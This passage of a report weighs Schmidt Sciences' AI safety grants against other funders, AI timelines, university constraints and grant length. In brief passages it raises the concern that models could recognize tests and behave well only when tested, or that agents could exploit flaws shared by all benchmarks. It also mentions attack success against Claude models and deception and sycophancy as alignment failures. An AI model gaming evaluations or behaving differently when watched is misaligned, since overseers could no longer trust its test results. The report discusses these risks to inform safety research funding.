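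| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to Northeastern University, probably 2022 | $562,128 | 2 years | Interpretability |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution, July 2026 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Not stated | Alignment theory, experiments and automated research |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple, 2024 | One major award for machine learning; several academic groups for other parts | Research horizon of 3 to 10 years | Mathematical guarantees for AI systems |

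The Northeastern grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended for David Bau's research, probably came from the 2022 round, since Bau is on the list of recipients. It looks much like a grant from the second round of Schmidt Sciences' program, but is slightly larger and a few months longer. For an ordinary university project, Schmidt Sciences offers roughly what other funders do, several hundred thousand dollars for one or two years. Its choice of universities is not unusual either.

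Under the upper tier of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, a university team could request $5 million over three years, nearly four times the Alignment Project's usual maximum and for a year longer. Coefficient Giving has given far more to single organizations such as Resolution, but Resolution is building a permanent staff, while the Schmidt call lets professors form a large team without leaving their universities. Schmidt Sciences has not yet announced an award of that size.

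The program also expects more from tests than Dalrymple or Resolution does. Dalrymple argues that a model's success in an evaluation gives very little confidence about situations the test did not cover, and therefore wants proofs. Resolution is looking for theoretical reasons to believe that good behavior under controlled conditions will continue elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences has put more of its own money into making tests better at predicting behavior. University groups can make progress on that within a three-year grant, but if the most capable models learn to recognize every test, the program will need the kind of theory the other two are funding.

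## Can university research pay off in time?

A three-year grant that began in autumn 2026 would end in autumn 2029. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. If OpenAI meets it, machines will be able to do much of the field's research during the second half of the project.

OpenAI also reported that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company's target for its own technology is not a neutral forecast, and the same report shows that people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

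### How soon, and according to whom

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a post in which Eric Schmidt called it reasonable to predict "specialized AI savants in every field within five years". That December, at Harvard, Schmidt predicted that AI would be able to learn on its own within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). A three-year grant starting in autumn 2026 would end just before that four-year period does, and a doctorate begun at the same time would end about two years after it.

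Schmidt often describes a "San Francisco consensus", the belief among people in the industry that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow. In a March 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt said the consensus was two to three years, but also that self-improvement was "not happening yet" and that the science for it did not exist. An undated blog post, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, gives three years for the consensus and six for Schmidt's more conservative estimate. So the program's founder expects very capable AI around the end of the decade, somewhat later than many people in the industry do.

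Other forecasters differ by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecasting model.

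Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is far less certain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself quickly with a fixed supply of computing power.

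A deliberate slowdown would give universities more time, but Lifland and colleagues assume there won't be a substantial one. A slowdown that covers only some models may achieve little. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers switched to other models, and this made up for about 85% of the drop.

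### Hiring, publishing and training

Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160 million grant, contrasts AI companies with research done "at academic speed". Resolution says its own grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. More than nine months after opening its third call, Schmidt Sciences had not announced any awards from it. A private negotiation with one organization is naturally faster than an open competition, but a university group still has to wait for the result.

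The professor then has to hire, and American departments usually admit doctoral students once a year, to start in the autumn. A professor who won a grant in autumn 2026 could recruit over the winter. The new student would start in autumn 2027, about six months before OpenAI's target date, and graduate around 2032.

The program's first papers came out one to twelve months after the awards, which shows that the delay isn't inevitable. The groups could publish quickly because they already had students and software in place, and because computer scientists post papers online without waiting for a journal. But such speed favors established groups over newcomers.

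Training new researchers is one of the main things universities do. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, so someone else has to train them, and universities are set up to do that.

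How much this is worth depends on which forecast is right. If AI replaces researchers in 2027, a student who graduates in 2032 will be too late, although doctoral students do useful research long before they graduate. If Erdil's median date is right, the same student would have eight years to work after graduating.

Separate groups also learn from each other slowly. Resolution argues that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, organizations that exchange ideas every six months will have very few exchanges before then. A three-year grant would allow about six exchanges. Schmidt Sciences' preference in 2026 for collaborations between laboratories may help, but researchers at different universities will still talk less often than colleagues in one building.

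### Computing and access to models

In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, compared with the $100,000 a doctoral student or postdoc might cost. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. At that rate, one person would spend an average first-round grant of $370,000 in about 53 working days.

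Universities can do more than these figures suggest. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University tested what academics can do with their own hardware. Another research group had trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 64 graphics processors in three days. Khandelwal's team found that four processors could do the same training in 18 days, using 72 processor-days instead of 192. That is enough for studying how training shapes a model, but leading models are far larger.

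Some useful research needs very little computing, such as running a do-nothing agent to find faulty benchmark tasks. Better statistics, such as importance sampling, can reduce the computing that other tests need. A university group has an advantage on these problems only if it has better ideas, since a company can use the same statistics and run more trials.

Access to models is harder to replace. Resolution expects developers to withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods, and to share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. A large nonprofit can spread that expense over many projects. A university department, with its many visitors and student laptops, would struggle to meet these security requirements, and a three-year grant for one group would not pay for them.

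Researchers who wait for public models also have little time with each one. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian of an interview with Eric Schmidt, reports that a new model becomes outdated in about five months. An 18-month project would then span three or four generations of models, and its findings would have to carry over from one generation to the next to be worth much when the project ends.

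### Independence, and Schmidt's stake in Anthropic

One advantage outsiders have over a company's own staff is that they can publish bad news about its products. Resolution gives this as a reason for not joining an AI company. If its research finds only obstacles to alignment, it wants to be free to say so loudly. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it funded the Alignment Project, writing that no single organization could ensure that AI is safe and beneficial.

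Schmidt predicted at Harvard that somebody would eventually have to say, "We just went too far." Tenured professors are well placed to say so because they keep their jobs whether or not a model goes on sale, but they may have trouble knowing when it has happened because they see so little of what goes on inside the companies.

The program's money is not entirely independent of the industry either. Fore (2026) reported in October, in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, that Schmidt, the program's founder, owns roughly 1% of Anthropic. If Anthropic goes public at its target valuation of $2 trillion, his stake could be worth $20 billion, which is 2,000 times what the program spent on its first 27 projects. A grantee who finds a serious flaw in Anthropic's model, Claude, could therefore reduce the value of his stake.

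Nothing in the published results suggests that this has influenced them. The Ohio State group, for example, published high attack success rates against Claude models. Influence on the choice of subjects would be harder to detect, because nobody outside Schmidt Sciences knows which proposals it rejected. The organization could reduce this doubt by publishing how it handles conflicts of interest.

### Research that no product needs

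Schmidt Sciences justifies paying academics partly on the grounds that companies have weak incentives to do basic safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted by approach the 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered which approaches the companies would have an incentive to pursue.

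The survey found few or no company papers on safety among groups of agents, model organisms, or systems that are safe by design. Companies' incentives to study these topics were also not expected to grow much. The program's 2026 agenda covers the first two. This is some evidence that Schmidt Sciences is funding research that would not otherwise happen, although the survey is more than two years old and counts only what companies chose to publish.

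Resolution argues more broadly that most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. It attributes this to the pressure of urgent work on the next model. Universities have their own pressures towards uniformity, since students need publications and reviewers like familiar methods. But professors don't all work to the same release date, so their research is less likely to change direction all at once.

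These advantages matter most for research whose results outlast the models studied. A company can nearly always fix a fault in its current product sooner than a professor can, but it has less reason to spend two years finding out whether honesty tests measure honesty. A good answer to that question would still be useful to every company afterwards.

### What longer grants do for discovery

The best-known evidence on long grants comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints researchers for five years and lets them change direction freely. It usually renews them at least once and gives those it drops time to wind down their research. An ordinary NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for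 a specified project. A scientist whose project fails may not get another grant.

The economists followed 73 scientists Hughes appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Hughes picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. The economists therefore gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

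By their estimate, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Their research also moved towards newer topics. Both findings are what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

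The study is weaker evidence about the effect of grant length than people often assume. Hughes funding formally lasts around five years, and the grants it is compared with last three to five. The two differ more in how the funder treats failure and in whether it funds a person or a project. Hughes also gives its scientists more money, prestige and advice from leading colleagues, and the economists could not separate these effects. They also could not rule out that Hughes is good at spotting people who are about to succeed.

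Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They offered a large sample of American academics hypothetical grants whose size and duration varied at random, and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. All of these effects were small, and most researchers would give up very little money for extra time. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners work. They measured what researchers said they would do, which may differ from what they do with a real grant.

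Together, the two studies suggest that the program's move from 18 months to three years may have changed grantees' behavior less than it seems. Schmidt Sciences makes yearly payments that depend on progress, which is closer to the NIH model than to Hughes, even if the organization is lenient in practice. Extending grants to five years on the same terms might make little difference, but openly tolerating failure might change behavior a good deal, even with a two-year grant.

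It is uncertain how far findings from biology apply to AI. A cell works the same way after ten years of failed experiments, so a biologist who finally succeeds has still learned something about cells. Someone who spends ten years on one neural network design may succeed after everyone has stopped using it. The biologists also had no deadline. Azoulay and colleagues counted citations over many years, and a discovery that took 15 years to prove useful would have counted as a success.

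The finding about failure probably applies to AI safety better than the finding about patience does. A researcher in biology or AI safety who has to show progress every year will avoid questions that might produce nothing. Both findings may apply to mathematical research on AI safety, which, like biology, has a stable subject.

### When AI does the research

Research may take less time if AI can do some of it. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether it can in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents had to propose training methods and data that would improve a small open model's scores on several safety benchmarks without greatly reducing its general ability.

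The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations designed to expose bad behavior, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the results, which suggests that the agents may not need expert guidance on problems of this type.

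All ten problems came with a way to score results. In *TASTE* (2026), also from August, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton studied a task without one, asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even the best model might have done no better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

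The human figure shows that experts disagree about research too. A test could instead compare AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared those proposals with papers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete plans.

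An unusual proposal might contain an idea that everybody else missed, so experts also rated the AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The AI proposals with ideas that no human paper shared scored lowest.

OpenAI's records support the same conclusion. High-level planning accounts for very little of what its researchers' agents write, and the company expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In late 2026, AI could improve a score faster than experts, and sometimes better, but people still had to decide what was worth measuring.

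One possible inference is that slow academic experiments are losing their value. Suppose a university group spends 18 months testing four ways to make a model less sycophantic. If agents can test dozens in a week, the group's results will be of little interest by the time it publishes them. This threatens the many projects in the program's second cohort that involve a fix. The Ohio State method for ranking instructions was already becoming outdated quickly without competition from agents.

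The opposite inference is that good problems and sound measurements are now worth more. Before agents can solve a problem, someone has to define it and build a test for it, and that test determines what the agents produce. Automation also makes errors in a test more serious. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 questions, and each version deceives users 5% of the time, the luckiest version could seem to have cut deception by a quarter. Automated researchers might test 1,000 versions. The luckiest would then score about 3%, and deception would seem to have fallen by 40%.

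Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, along with other checks. A flaw shared by every test would be more dangerous, because the agents would learn to exploit it and researchers couldn't detect it from the scores. For example, if all the tests looked unlike real use, agents could find training methods that made a model behave well only when it recognized a test.

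The two inferences are compatible because they apply to different projects. Agents may compete with research that tries to lower the score for a known failure, but they help research on construct and predictive validity, or on what counts as misalignment. By that standard, the 2026 agenda suits the coming years better than the second call did, because it emphasizes validity.

The advantage may not last. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to acquire good research judgment soon. When they fit their model to METR's estimate, it typically implies that AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the results from *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste*, but those papers concern judging and writing proposals, and researchers use much of their judgment to choose the next experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI with human experts on that kind of judgment.

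### Can theory catch up?

Resolution argues that automation could make theory one of the better choices for research that has to pay off soon, although it would seem to be the worst. It says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A proof can help distinguish real progress from apparent progress, which becomes harder when machines produce results faster than people can read them.

Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 claims about how to train a safe model, and 100 are correct. Experiments confirm 90% of the correct claims and mistakenly confirm 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 90 correct claims and 180 wrong ones, so only a third of the confirmed claims are correct. Now suppose theorists also check whether each confirmed claim follows from reasonable assumptions, and 80% of the correct claims and 5% of the wrong ones pass. That leaves 72 correct claims and 9 wrong ones, so 89% of the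 remaining claims are correct.

The calculation holds only if the two checks miss different errors. If one AI system designs the experiments and writes the proofs, the same misunderstanding could pass both checks. Resolution also wants experimental tests of claims it has formally proved, because its theories will be simplified descriptions of real training.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-founded Resolution after serving as chief scientist at UK AISI, also thinks that theoretical research may be unusually easy to automate. Tom Reed, summarizing an interview with Irving, writes that models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. Reed adds that negative results would be valuable too, because a proof that some approach to alignment can't work could justify abandoning it or slowing AI development.

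AI's mathematical record makes this plausible. Resolution cites the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The summary of Schmidt's October interview mentions ten difficult problems that AI had solved in a month. But in that interview, Schmidt doubted that current AI could have discovered general relativity from the mathematics available in 1902.

Resolution similarly questions whether automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are trying to help. It suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that AI does not yet do this as well as the best researchers. The difficulty of proving anything about honesty shows that definitions are most of the problem in alignment.

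If the argument is right, it also supports university theorists. They are good at choosing definitions, and AI could reduce the time they spend on proofs and calculations. But they would need money to use AI at something like OpenAI's rates, which is a reason to give them larger grants than theorists have traditionally needed. Resolution expects to need at least ten times its first round of funding if its approach works, mostly because automated research uses so much computing.

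### Eighteen months or five years: a worked example

A hypothetical example can quantify the choice between short and long projects. In it, developers decide at some point whether to let AI systems run most of their own research, and safety results matter only if they are available then and still valid. Three projects start in January 2027 and have the same total budget, so the shorter ones employ more people at once.

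- A study of current models takes 18 months. It has a 60% chance of success and is worth 1 unit, but its findings expire two years after it ends.
- A new method of measurement also takes 18 months and is worth 1 unit. It is harder to achieve, with a 40% chance of success, but it does not expire.
- A theoretical project takes five years and has only a 20% chance of success. It is worth 5 units and does not expire.

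Each project's expected value is its chance of success times its worth times the probability that developers make the decision while the result is available and valid. The next table gives three invented distributions for the date of that decision. The early one loosely follows Kokotajlo's forecast, and the late one is closer to Erdil's.

| Date of the decision | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
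| Before mid-2028 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Mid-2030 to the end of 2031 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 2032 or later | 15% | 40% | 70% |

Under the early distribution, the decision has a 40% chance of coming after mid-2028, so the measurement project's expected value is 0.4 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.16. The other results follow the same way.

| Project | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
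| Study of current models, 18 months | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Method of measurement, 18 months | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Theory, five years | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The measurement project beats the study of current models in every column because its results are more durable, although both take 18 months and the study is more likely to succeed. A real study of current models would also protect people using those models today, a benefit the example leaves out.

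Even under the early distribution, the five-year theory project nearly matches the measurement project, because a 15% chance of having enough time is worth a lot when the possible benefit is large. A funder who gave the three distributions equal weight would value theory at 0.42 and measurement at 0.27. Theory's lead depends heavily on the assumption that successful theory is worth five times as much. At three times as much, theory's average would fall to 0.25.

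Automation changes the early column most. If AI halved the time for the theoretical project, the project would finish in mid-2029. Assuming that half of the 20% in the second row falls after that date, its expected value would double to 0.30. The measurement project's expected value would also rise, to 0.28, if it finished in nine months and half of the 60% in the first row were still to come.

If the decision comes early, fewer safety results would also be available, which could make each one more valuable. Suppose any result is worth three times as much if developers need it before mid-2030. With the original project lengths, the measurement project's average rises to 0.41, while the theory project's stays at 0.42 because that project would finish too late to benefit. A funder who believed this would have little reason to prefer either project and could reasonably pay for both.
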